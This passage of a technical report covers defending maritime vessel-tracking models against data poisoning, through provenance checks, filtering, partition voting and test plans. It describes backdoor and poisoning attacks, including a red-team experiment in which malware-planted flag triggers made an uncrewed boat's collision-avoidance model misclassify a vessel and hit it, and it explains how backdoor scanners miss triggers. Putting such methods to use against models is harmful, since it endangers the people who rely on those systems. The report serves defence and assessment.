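This record is most useful when a source turns out to be bad. The false warship tracks came through shore stations but not satellites. A team that had recorded the type of receiver could have searched its archive for similar tracks and identified which models it had trained on them.

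The main drawback is the volume of records. Hershkovitz warns that tracking large flows of data creates many extra records and needs specialised infrastructure. The satellite archive behind *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* holds about 4.05 billion messages from 2020 alone. A team could reduce the volume by keeping one record per file instead of one per message, but it could then no longer separate a bad receiver from the good ones in the same file.

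If a tanker broadcasts a false position and a genuine receiver logs it, the provenance record will be accurate in every detail but won't reveal that the position is false. The NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised. An AIS provider could truthfully sign such a certificate while unknowingly selling thousands of false positions.

### Holding new data in quarantine

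The argument for delay is based on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles at known times twice a month. An attacker can make a false edit just before an article is copied, so that the copy includes it before other editors can reverse it. Researchers estimated that this could corrupt about 6.5 per cent of the English edition. The NSA recommends copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, because an attacker would then have to control the data for longer.

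An AIS archive has no volunteer editors to correct it, so delaying its use in training helps only if new evidence, such as a satellite image or an investigator's report, arrives in the meantime. The first false warship tracks stayed in commercial archives for more than five months before anyone exposed them. A six-month quarantine would have held them back until then, but a three-month one would have released them into training.

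The drawback of quarantining data is that the model learns about real changes late. With a six-month delay, a model would not have been trained on data from the March 2020 lockdowns until September. The team can still use quarantined data for live monitoring.

A team can also compare each new batch with older data, though the NSA's advice on interpreting the differences is doubtful for ships. The NSA treats slow change as more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt change as more likely to be an attack. Hershkovitz objects that attackers exploit this ambiguity, because gradual poisoning looks like natural drift. The objection is persuasive for shipping data, since the lockdowns caused abrupt but real changes in shipping, and the water-treatment experiments showed that screening forces an attacker to move slowly. A team that compares each batch only with the previous one could miss a slow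 shift, so it should also compare new batches with a fixed version from a few years back.

### Removing or discounting suspect reports

Many reports that fail a check are accidental errors. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2025) examined commercial records of tankers in the Baltic from 2012 to mid-2022. Some "moored" tankers had a recorded speed of 102 knots. These readings are probably missing values, because AIS uses the top of its speed scale to mean that no speed is available. Another 707 records, from 2018, described a tanker as engaged in fishing. The share of records with no status rose from 3 per cent in 2012 to 7 per cent in 2021.

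Instead of deleting a suspect track, a team can give it less weight. The model then learns by minimising

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

where L is the model's error on each track and w is that track's weight. Twenty suspect tracks with a weight of 0.2 count as four. An honest ship with a faulty sensor still contributes something to the model this way, but so does a dishonest one.

Whichever it chooses, the team should deal with the whole suspicious stretch of a track, not only the impossible jump at its start. A maritime team would do better to keep rejected tracks in a separate archive, as evidence of deception and useful examples for testing, although the NSA advises against storing suspicious data at all.

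### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose an archive contains 20,000 tracks, of which 100 are false. A filter catches 80 per cent of the false tracks and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the honest ones. An honest track is one that was truthfully reported, even if it belongs to a smuggler broadcasting a true position.

| | Before filtering | Rejected | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks | 100 | 80 | 20 |
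| Honest tracks | 19,900 | 398 | 19,502 |
| Share that is false | 0.5% | 17% | 0.1% |

Five out of six rejected tracks are genuine. If each track took 15 minutes to review, an analyst would need about three working weeks to review all 478.

The 20 remaining false tracks make up 0.1 per cent of the whole dataset, but if they all belong to one route with 40 genuine tracks, they make up a third of that route's data. If that share persists, the earlier formula gives an eventual shift of half a radius for a detector that measures distance from an average. At 0.1 per cent, the shift would be a thousandth of a radius.

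The true share of false tracks could be higher, because the 2 per cent error rate is an average. Honest tracks on a quiet route look unusual to a filter trained mostly on busy routes, so it may reject more of them. If it rejected ten of the 40 honest tracks, the false share would rise to 40 per cent.

Contamination therefore has to be measured by route and ship type, because an average for the whole archive is almost no guide to the places most at risk. A single alarm threshold has the same problem. In *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance*, a single threshold flagged 234 test tracks, while separate thresholds for each combination of vessel type and status flagged 292. Only 156 tracks were on both lists. The tracks had no confirmed labels, so the comparison doesn't show which list was more accurate, but it does show that a single threshold can leave out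 many tracks that separate thresholds would flag.

### Confirming a sample

A real team doesn't know how many false tracks remain, so it has to estimate the number by checking a sample of tracks against evidence that doesn't come from AIS, such as satellite images or port records. A ship registry can confirm a vessel's type if its entry wasn't copied from an AIS broadcast.

Where the team looks matters more than how many tracks it checks. In the example, a random sample of 300 from the whole training set would include none of the 20 false tracks about 73 per cent of the time. Even a clean sample of n tracks shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false share is below roughly

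3/n

For 300 tracks that is 1 per cent, ten times the actual share. But ten tracks drawn from the 60 on the affected route would include at least one false track 99 per cent of the time. The team wouldn't know in advance which route was affected, so it would have to sample every sensitive route. For 50 routes, that would take 500 checks.

These figures assume that every check gives the right answer, but people often miss poisoned data when they judge it by its appearance. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), human inspectors removed 91.67 per cent of examples whose labels alone were false, but missed 85 per cent or more in some settings where the attacker had altered the examples themselves. An analyst looking at a plausible false track on a chart is in much the same position, so the outside evidence is worth paying for. Voyages that no camera or port official recorded will remain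 unconfirmed.

### Keeping a small trusted set

Some tracks should come only from sources that no outsider can influence. An agency could use the voyages of its own vessels, along with merchant voyages that officials confirmed by sight and, along the way, by satellite. It can then judge the rest of the data against these tracks.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested this idea on ordinary classifiers. They fitted a separate filter to the trusted examples of each class. One version scores a new example x by

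q(x) = distance from x to its fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label

and rejects x if q(x) is above a threshold t. If 99 per cent of the trusted examples score below t, about 1 per cent of honest new data will be lost.

In a test of telling handwritten ones from sevens, poisoned examples equal to 20 per cent of the training set raised the error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 per cent. The best filters cut it to about 7 per cent. However, the trusted set in this test had 800 examples, as many as the training set, whereas a maritime agency would have far fewer confirmed tracks than unconfirmed ones.

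The trusted set also has to be very clean. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who gains access to it can poison the filter too, and according to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, poisoning less than 3 per cent of such a set may seriously harm the defences that rely on it. In a set of 500 tracks, that is fewer than 15.

A training set with no false data can still be unrepresentative. Officials mostly verify ships that call at well-run ports, so the set may contain hundreds of ferries but no tankers waiting off an Arctic terminal. A filter trained on that set would reject legitimate Arctic traffic as anomalous.

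### Freezing each version

Once the training set is ready, the team freezes it and records its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single digit of one vessel position produces a different code. The NSA recommends checking the database before every training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing everything. The team adds each correction as a new entry, signed by the person who made it.

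Hashes can also reveal tampering in downloaded data. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images at its addresses. The NSA estimates that an effective attack of this kind can cost as little as $60. If the list's compilers published a hash for each image, a developer can detect a replaced image and discard it.

A frozen version of the dataset should also specify which ships are for training and which are for testing. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* split its data by MMSI so that no vessel would appear in both groups. A ship that changed its flag and MMSI could still appear in both, so it is better to split by IMO number.

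Computing hashes costs almost nothing, but storing every version of the data that a working model has learned from costs more. Hershkovitz adds that permanent records can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. The greater limitation is that any track already false when the team froze the archive still gets a valid hash.

### Looking for outliers

The simplest way to search a dataset for poisoned examples is to look for ones that differ from the rest. Hershkovitz lists several ways to do this, including clustering the data and comparing each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and says they are fast, need few resources and are effective against crude attacks.

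These defences work much less well when the poison is plausible. Paudice and colleagues compared two attacks on a spam filter, each with 20 per cent poison. In the first, they designed the poisoned messages to do as much damage as possible, which made them unlike real mail. In the second, they took real messages at random and changed only the labels.

| Attack on the spam filter | Error with no defence | Error after removing outliers |
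|---|---|---|
| Specially designed messages | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Real messages with false labels | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The error rate without poison was 11.2 per cent. Removing outliers undid nearly all the damage from the designed messages, but less than half of that from the false labels. A false track that shows a tanker waiting at an ordinary anchorage resembles the false labels, because the track looks normal.

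False tracks can also make one another look normal. If the filter measures each track's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the archive, six nearly identical false tracks are enough, because each has the other five close by. Measuring distance only to trusted tracks avoids this, as long as those tracks cover the area.

### When the outlier is a real crime

An outlier filter may delete the voyages that an agency wants to find. A statistically rare track isn't necessarily important, as Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, but important tracks are often rare. Truthfully reported transfers of sanctioned oil at sea might account for ten tracks in 20,000, and a filter that rejects 2 per cent of honest traffic could easily reject all ten.

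Removing examples of real crimes from the training data helps an anomaly detector but harms a classifier or risk model that needs them to recognise illicit voyages. Both kinds of model perform worse when the filter removes unusual but lawful traffic, which will later set off false alarms or be misclassified.

Routine cleaning can have the same effect. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* discarded rare combinations of vessel type and status, and removed tracks with extreme gaps in time or distance. These steps are sensible when satellite reception is patchy, but a long gap may also mean a ship switched off its transponder to load cargo. A person should therefore review rejected tracks from sensitive areas before anyone discards them, and move tracks of confirmed crimes to a separate labelled collection.

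### Measuring influence and looking for odd clusters

Another method ignores how an example looks and measures what it does to the model. The influence of a track z is

error of the model trained without z − error of the model trained with z

where both errors come from the same trusted test tracks. A negative value means that the model does better without z, so z deserves a closer look.

Calculating each track's effect directly requires one retraining per track. At ten minutes each, 20,000 retrainings would take about 139 days. Paudice and colleagues describe a shortcut from 2017, influence functions, that estimates each example's effect without retraining.

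Measuring each track's influence on the model can expose a plausible false track that an outlier filter would miss, but it can miss false tracks that act as a group. In the example of 20 false tracks among 60, removing one lowers the false share only from 33.3 to 32.2 per cent, which barely changes the model. The team would have to remove all 20 together to see their effect. Good provenance records make this easier because the team can leave out everything from one operator, receiver or month at a time, and retrain a few dozen times instead of thousands. The measurement can show harm only if the test tracks include the kind of illicit voyage that the poison is meant to hide.

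The remaining method examines the features that a trained neural network computes from each track. Tracks with the same label usually have similar features. If the network has learned to recognise some of them by a hidden trigger, those tracks may form a separate cluster that an analyst can inspect.

A summer ferry route could also produce a small cluster, so a cluster alone doesn't prove poisoning. The analysis can also miss poison. Hershkovitz explains that attacks without a trigger leave no distinctive signature, and that attackers can defeat this kind of analysis by spreading a trigger over several features. The primer also reports that many of the best detectors do little better than chance when poison makes up less than 1 per cent of the data, and in the worked example it makes up 0.1 per cent.

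Searching one route at a time might help, because false tracks then make up a third of the data. But that leaves only 60 tracks to analyse, and nobody appears to have tested the approach on ships.

### Synthetic tracks

If a team can't find the poisoned data, it can try to add enough clean data to reduce its share. The NSA suggests this, including the use of artificial variations of existing examples, provided that few examples are poisoned. A third of the 60 tracks on the example route are false, so the team would need 340 more honest tracks, for a total of 380, to bring the false share down to 5 per cent. If it generated them by varying the existing 60, about a third of the new tracks would be copies of false voyages and the false share wouldn't change. The team has to train the generator on trusted tracks, or on clean data about somewhere else.

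Zaman, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *AIS-CycleGen*, took the second approach. One network, G, converts tracks from one region into the style of another, and a second network, F, converts them back. Training penalises the difference between the original track x and the result of the round trip:

|F(G(x)) − x|

Another network learns to tell generated tracks from real ones, which pushes G to produce more realistic tracks. Adding the generated data reduced the average error of three arrival-time prediction models by 13 to 14 per cent.

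Zaman and colleagues estimated missing values by drawing a smooth curve through the known points. If a tanker had stopped transmitting its position to load at a sanctioned port, this method would show an uneventful passage instead. A surveillance team should leave long gaps unfilled.

Synthetic data can also supply labelled examples of rare behaviour. Hwang and colleagues had a language model rate each moment of a real track from 0 to 1 for how plausible an anomaly would be there. Fixed equations then altered the track and assigned the labels. For a false jump in position, the sideways displacement had to be at least

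3 × (1 + a) × μ

where a is the rating and μ is the track's average sideways deviation. With a rating of 0.5 and an average deviation of 20 metres, the jump is at least 90 metres. The other two types were sudden changes of course and speed, and near misses between ships. These are mainly safety problems, so an agency concerned with sanctions would have to write its own scenarios, and its model might still recognise only the kinds of deception that somebody thought to include.

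Other researchers generate vessel tracks for simulators. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) varies real routes to create dangerous encounters for testing autonomous ships. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic positions and speeds.

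All of this work has legitimate purposes, but it also shows that realistic tracks now take little computing power to produce. Zaman and colleagues trained their system in about four hours on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Their evidence of realism is limited. One of their two main measures relies on a network built to recognise images, and a track that scores well on it might still fail a check against nearby ships. Even so, filters that judge only the shape of a track will probably become less reliable. Satellite images remain a useful check because generating a track doesn't make a ship appear in them.

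Developers should also mark their synthetic tracks in the provenance record and keep them out of any shared feed, so that the tracks don't spread as the simulated racing yachts did.

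## Training and testing a model to withstand poisoning

Some false tracks will pass any filter, so developers also need training methods that limit how much a few false tracks can change the model. Assessors then have to check that these methods work, but they have little earlier research to draw on because most published maritime tests cover evasion rather than poisoning.

### Robust statistics

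A robust statistic is one that a few extreme values can't shift far. Suppose nine honest tankers wait 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 hours off a terminal. The mean wait is 6.3 hours and the median is 6. If three more ships broadcast false waits of 40 hours, the mean rises to 14.8 hours but the median only to 7. A trimmed mean of all twelve waits, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the values before averaging, is 7.2 hours.

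The median depends on how many values are false, not on how extreme they are. If a share v of all the values is false, and they all lie above the honest ones, the new median is the honest value at the quantile

0.5/(1 − v)

If an attacker's false values all lie above the honest ones, the median of the combined data is the 53rd percentile of the honest values when 5 per cent of the data is false, and the 75th when a third is false. When half is false, the attacker controls the median.

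An alarm threshold is much more vulnerable, because developers usually set it near the top of the range. If 99 per cent of training tracks are supposed to fall below it, the quantile becomes 0.99/(1 − v), which reaches 1 when only 1 per cent of the data is false. If more than 1 per cent is false, the attacker can choose the threshold. Setting the threshold on the small trusted set is therefore safer, although the estimate will be rough, because only five out of 500 trusted tracks would lie above a 99 per cent threshold.

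For a neural network, one option is Sever, a method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019. It trains a model, removes the examples that would shift its parameters unusually far in a common direction, and trains it again. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that Sever's guarantee depends on assumptions about the clean data and applies to the model as a whole, not to individual predictions. Rare but honest voyages may also shift the parameters unusually far, so Sever could discard some of the tracks that an agency most needs.

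### Comparing different kinds of model

In *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Rowe (2023) recommends training several kinds of model on the same data and comparing their answers. Attackers usually expect a neural network, and Rowe argues that an input that fools one kind of model rarely fools another, so frequent disagreements are suspicious. Even a simple decision tree can expose a neural network's worst mistakes.

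This works only if the training data is sound, as Rowe acknowledges. If 30 tankers declare themselves fishing vessels, every good classifier trained on those labels will learn the same error, so the models will agree. Inputs that fool several models may also be less rare than Rowe suggests. Walter and colleagues note that printed patches designed to fool one image model often fool others.

Comparing models is more useful against poisoning when false data affects some of them less than others. In the water-treatment experiments, 1 per cent contamination halved the score of one neural network, while principal component analysis lost very little even at higher levels. A maritime team could run both kinds of detector and review the tracks that only principal component analysis flags. It could also compare models trained on data from different years, since a recent falsification campaign would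 affect only the newer model.

### Voting among models trained on separate ships

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, gives a mathematical guarantee. Developers use a fixed rule to divide the training set into k parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote. Each training item belongs to only one part, so adding or removing an item can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

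(n₁ − n₂)/2 changes, rounded down

Suppose 51 models vote on a track, 40 for "suspicious" and 11 for "ordinary". The margin is 29 votes, and each switched vote reduces it by two, so 14 poisoned items cannot change the result. At worst, they would leave the count at 26 to 25, and a fifteenth could then reverse it.

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the items. It also applies to poison already in the training set, so if up to 14 of the items are false, the models would have reached the same verdict without them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add that the method covers backdoors if the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. The guarantee covers only the verdict's stability, so a protected verdict can still be wrong, and a vote of 26 to 25 has no protection.

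For ship data, developers should treat each vessel as one item and use its IMO number to put all its messages into the same part. A ship that reports every ten seconds sends 8,640 messages a day, so if individual messages were scattered across the 51 parts, one ship could corrupt every model. Grouping by vessel also protects against altered data. In the general version of the method, an altered item may move to another part, so it counts as one removal and one addition, and the guarantee would shrink from 14 items to seven.

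The vessel also has to be verified. Someone who can inject records into a provider's feed could invent 15 ships, each with its own IMO number, with almost no effort. If developers accept only vessels that a registry, port or satellite image has confirmed, the attacker needs 15 real ships.

Some attackers have that many. An operator with 20 tankers could exceed the limit unless developers know who controls them and put the whole fleet into one part. GPS spoofing can affect every ship in an area, and therefore every part. Wang and Feizi mention a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period to protect against attacks that start late or don't last long. It could limit the damage from a week of GPS spoofing, but not from falsification that continues all year.

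The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images. The last column shows how many added or removed items the vote could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
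| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models raises the theoretical maximum number of poisoned items the vote can tolerate, which is half the number of models, but on harder tasks the models become too inaccurate to agree. Protection is again weakest in quiet waters. If an area has only 60 tanker tracks, 51 models would get about one each. Five models would get 12 each, but even a unanimous vote would tolerate only two false ships. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports the same difficulty with sparse network data. When an attacker could corrupt both labels and links, the researchers could split the data into only about ten parts, which left hardly any protection against even one poisoned item.

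Levine and Feizi also offer a version for cases where only the labels are suspect. Each model learns general features from all the examples, without their labels, but is given only the labels in its own part of the data. With 50 models, accuracy on the photographs rose from 70.2 to 90.9 per cent. With 1,000 models it was still 89.0 per cent, and the vote tolerated 392 false labels. This version could suit radar images from Sentinel-1, since a shipowner can falsify a ship's declared type but not the image, though it wouldn't suit AIS tracks, which may themselves be false. Nobody appears to have tried either version on ships.

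The computing requirements are manageable. Wang and Feizi trained 16 small models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14, but that delay would rarely matter to an agency that reviews voyages over hours or days.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing training examples in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) refines it by using knowledge of the models' internals to calculate how many false labels the models can withstand.

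Voting may also work better in practice than is guaranteed. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10 per cent of a language model's training data. The attack succeeded 9 to 47 per cent of the time against a single model but at most 3 per cent against a vote of 20 models, even though most or all of the 20 had probably received some poisoned data.

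### The Naval Postgraduate School experiment

In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024), Rowe, Lipow and colleagues ran the most direct published test of ship classifiers on manipulated tracks. They used a week of data from American coastal waters in December 2021, with nearly 45 million records from 23,787 ships. They discarded 71 per cent of the records because the ship had barely moved, and 37,678 more because the implied speed was above 100 knots. This left 15,590 tracks.

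The researchers reduced each track to a short list of features and trained nine fairly simple classifiers to predict the ship's type. They then altered eight numerical features:

- the ship's length, and the ratio of its width to its length;
- its average speed, and how much the speed varied;
- the number of straight stretches and of sharp accelerations;
- its average distance from the nearest port;
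- the share of the recording period that the track covered.

Each alteration moved a value X by a fraction k of its distance from the feature's lowest value m (a second version used the highest):

X′ = X + k(X − m)

The fraction k ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If a ship scored 0.6 on a feature that ranged from 0 to 1, setting k to −0.5 would halve its score to 0.3.

The accuracy of the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 100 to 99.7 per cent under large negative alterations. Both logistic models lost much more accuracy, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, performed about 70 per cent worse at k = −1 than at k = 1. Decision tables were fairly robust overall, but changes to the distance from port cut their accuracy by nearly 90 per cent in the worst cases. Some alterations made a model more accurate. Altering two features at once was rarely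 more effective than altering one, because the second change could cancel the first.

Rowe and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities. They argued that changes large enough to do serious damage would be obvious to anyone who inspected the data.

The random forest's result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tested the models on altered copies of the training data. The forest's perfect starting score suggests that it had memorised those ships. Elsewhere in the study, classification accuracy was 83.1 per cent, or 93.9 per cent after the researchers combined cargo ships and tankers into one class. A model may still recognise a ship from its training data when one feature changes, but that doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar ship.

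The alterations were also unlike a real attack. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a crew can't simply change its vessel's average distance from port, because it would have to falsify the whole track consistently. The researchers also didn't search for the changes most likely to fool each model. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) does this for road vehicles, looking for altered paths that mislead a prediction model but remain physically possible and consistent with what the driver was doing. A similar search for altered vessel tracks would be a much harder test of the maritime models.

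The experiment's biggest limitation as a test of poisoning is that nobody retrained the models on the altered data, so it measured evasion instead. Rowe and colleagues remark that changing the training data is an easier way to deceive a model, if an attacker can do it. Another team could test poisoning with the same public data by altering some ships' tracks or declared types, retraining all nine classifiers, and testing them on honest ships that were not in the training set.

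### Attacking an uncrewed boat

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Walter and colleagues at the University of Plymouth devised RED-AI, a five-stage framework for red-teaming the AI on autonomous vessels. The red team agrees the scope with the owner, gathers information and models the threat, attacks the system, reports the weaknesses with suggested fixes, and retests the system. The framework's checklist covers who trained the model and whether they reused public data. It also classes continuous learning as a higher-risk technique, which is relevant to any ship detector that updates itself on live traffic.

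The researchers tried the framework on collision-avoidance software from the *Bauza*, an uncrewed experimental boat that the university operates for the Royal Navy. They assumed an insider could plug a USB device into a developer's computer. Malware on the device added a multicoloured flag to some training images and changed the labels of those images. For safety, the researchers tried the riskier attacks on a smaller boat with the same software. The poisoned model recognised another vessel correctly until the flag came into view, then misclassified the vessel, and the boat ran into it.

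Bright flags worked from further away than camouflage patterns, and salt and water on the camera housing seemed to weaken the attack. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can work in real conditions at sea, but the attack required access to the developer's files, which a tanker crew wouldn't normally have.

The malware could also alter the validation and test images, and the developers' own checks would then look normal. An assessor therefore needs test data that the developers have never held. Walter and colleagues also trained a neural network to find poisoned images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a dataset with 100 poisoned images, it would find 71 of them and wrongly flag about ten clean ones. The network can help an assessor choose which images to inspect, but it misses too many poisoned images to show that a dataset is clean.

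### Combining AIS, radar and camera

In a later study, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, gave the *Bauza* separate models for AIS, radar and camera images. Software then checks whether another sensor detects the same object, whether the positions match, and whether the ship's declared size fits its radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the model's confidence by a fixed amount δ:

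final confidence = starting confidence ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃

The software keeps the result between 0 and 1. If each adjustment is 0.3, a false AIS contact that starts at 0.8 and fails all three checks drops to 0.

To measure the benefit, the researchers compared each confidence score with the correct value, 1 for a real object and 0 for a false one. The table gives the average squared error, so lower values are better.

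| Test | Separate models | Combined system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Small changes across the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The reduction of up to 100 per cent that the paper reports for spoofing applies only to a single false contact. With three or five, false AIS and radar contacts may have confirmed one another. Walter and colleagues say that extra contacts give the system more to check. That fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the sharp deterioration from one to three. Ordinary JPEG compression also did better against small image changes, with an error of 0.195, but it does not help against false AIS contacts and can erase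 distant boats from the picture.

The study did not cover poisoning. Walter and colleagues infer that the system would help against it, because if a poisoned camera model mistook a buoy for a tanker, the buoy's small radar echo would contradict it. That is plausible near a ship or shore station with both sensors. It is less convincing for satellite surveillance if developers labelled all their training data from the same AIS declarations, since the models could then share an error. A tanker far out at sea also may not be visible to a second sensor.

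### Testing on invented anomalies

Confirmed illicit voyages are scarce, so researchers often test anomaly detectors on invented ones. Park and colleagues used sideways shifts, abnormal headings and abnormal speeds. Hwang and colleagues released a more systematic benchmark in June 2026. They inserted their three kinds of anomaly into the tracks of cargo ships and tankers off western Australia and tested 16 detectors on them.

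One of their measures, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the best result for each measure, which did not always come from the same detector.

| Invented anomaly | Best AUROC | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in position with no change in reported speed or course | 54.6% | 0.06 |
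| Abrupt changes of course and speed | 94.7% | 0.39 |
| A near miss between two ships | 75.4% | 0.16 |

Even the 94.7 per cent should be treated with some caution, because only about 2.4 per cent of the moments in that test were anomalous. A detector that wrongly flagged a few per cent of the normal moments would raise more false alarms than true ones. The F1 score of 0.39 is a better guide to an operator's workload. Rankings were also unstable, and the detector that did best on near misses when given 12 reports at a time was no better than guessing when given 24.

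The invented position jumps needed to be only a few times larger than a track's normal sideways variation, which might be less than 100 metres. The poor result for these jumps therefore doesn't mean that detectors would miss a tanker whose reported position leaps hundreds of miles. But a detector that catches abrupt turns might still miss a tanker that falsely reports waiting at anchor. The benchmark has no such case, and no identity swaps or false ship types. It also leaves out fishing vessels because their movements are too irregular for the equations, although fisheries monitors need to judge those movements.

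Invented anomalies also reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. If a team uses the same equations to generate both training and test examples, the model may score well only because it has learned those equations. One group should therefore build the detector and another should write the test voyages, preferably from investigators' accounts of real deception.

The benchmark doesn't include poisoned training data either, but its code is public, so a team could add some and retrain the detectors.

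### Scanning for backdoors

Retraining tests can't reveal a backdoor in a purchased model if the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Many scanners try to reconstruct it from the model itself. If t is the trigger pattern and m is the mask that marks its place in an image, the scanner looks for

the m and t that minimise L + λ × (size of m)

where L is small when the altered images all receive the same wrong answer, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. A clean model should need a large pattern to change its answer on many different images. If a tiny one is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

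*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the American intelligence agencies, describes ODSCAN, a scanner of this kind for object detectors. It first selects the pairs of classes an attacker most likely targeted, which keeps the search to a few hundred seconds per model. The researchers tested it on 304 clean models and 290 with backdoors. They warn that a scanner will miss a backdoor if it can't reconstruct the trigger's precise form.

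That has already happened to ODSCAN. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on backdoors that affect a whole scene instead of one object, and it was right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The paper's new scanner, which examines the distribution of a detector's raw predictions, averaged about 96 per cent accuracy on the same attacks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that examines only the numbers in a model's final layer. It takes about a millisecond, needs no images, and was more than 97 per cent accurate on its developers' own benchmark.

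A clean scan is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoored model that none of three established scanners could reliably distinguish from a clean one. Scanners look for triggers, so they would also miss an anomaly detector that has learned to treat illicit voyages as normal. These studies used image models, and nobody appears to have tested a scanner on models of vessel tracks.

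### A test plan for assessors

An assessor could require the following tests before an agency puts a new or retrained model into use.

| Test | What the assessor should require | What a pass doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Results for each sensitive route and ship type, on confirmed tracks that the developers have never held | Kinds of deception missing from the test |
| Poisoned retraining | False tracks and false labels added to a copy of the training data, in numbers taken from the threat model | A more skilful attack, or poison already in the data |
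| Evasion | A search for physically possible tracks that the finished model wrongly accepts | Tracks that the search did not find |
| Comparison | The old model, the new one and a simpler one run on the same fixed set of tracks | An error that all three have learned |
| Backdoor scan | At least two scanners that work differently, for every model with parts from an outside supplier | Triggers that neither scanner can reconstruct |
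| Red team | An attempt to get harmless marked records into the training set through the normal supply chain | Routes that the team did not try |

The poisoned retraining matters most because it is the only test in the table that measures how the model responds to poisoned data. The team should repeat it several times with different random starting points, since two neural networks trained on the same data can differ by chance. They should also report the number of false vessels, not just percentages, especially in quiet areas.

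Assessors can check a scanner by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model. If the scanner misses it, a clean result for the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The pass mark should be in writing before the tests begin, and it should reflect how many illicit voyages the test contains. If a model catches all 30 illicit voyages in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to samples of training data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the model would have to catch all of about 300 illicit voyages, and few agencies have that many confirmed cases for a single route. Invented voyages can make up the shortfall, but the assessor should report those results separately. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the agency has to repeat the tests each time it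 retrains the model.

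## Running the system and responding to suspected poisoning

Once a model is in use, its operators have to decide whether to replace it with each retrained version, which alarms to investigate, and what to do if false data seems to have changed it. Hershkovitz advises them to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty.

### Approving a retrained model

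Before a new version of the model replaces the old one, the team should run both on stored tracks from the fixed trusted set of ordinary voyages and from past voyages that investigators have confirmed as illicit. Both runs should use the same sanctions lists and ship registers, so that any difference in the results comes from the model. The new training data should not include any of these voyages.

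A new version of the system can catch more confirmed cases overall while missing important ones that the old version caught. Suppose the old version catches 34 of 40 confirmed cases and the new one catches 35. The new version may have caught all six cases the old one missed, but missed five that the old one caught. If all five involved the same terminal, which accounted for only eight of the original 34, the team should look for a cause. Five cases chosen at random from those 34 would all involve that terminal only about once in 5,000 times.

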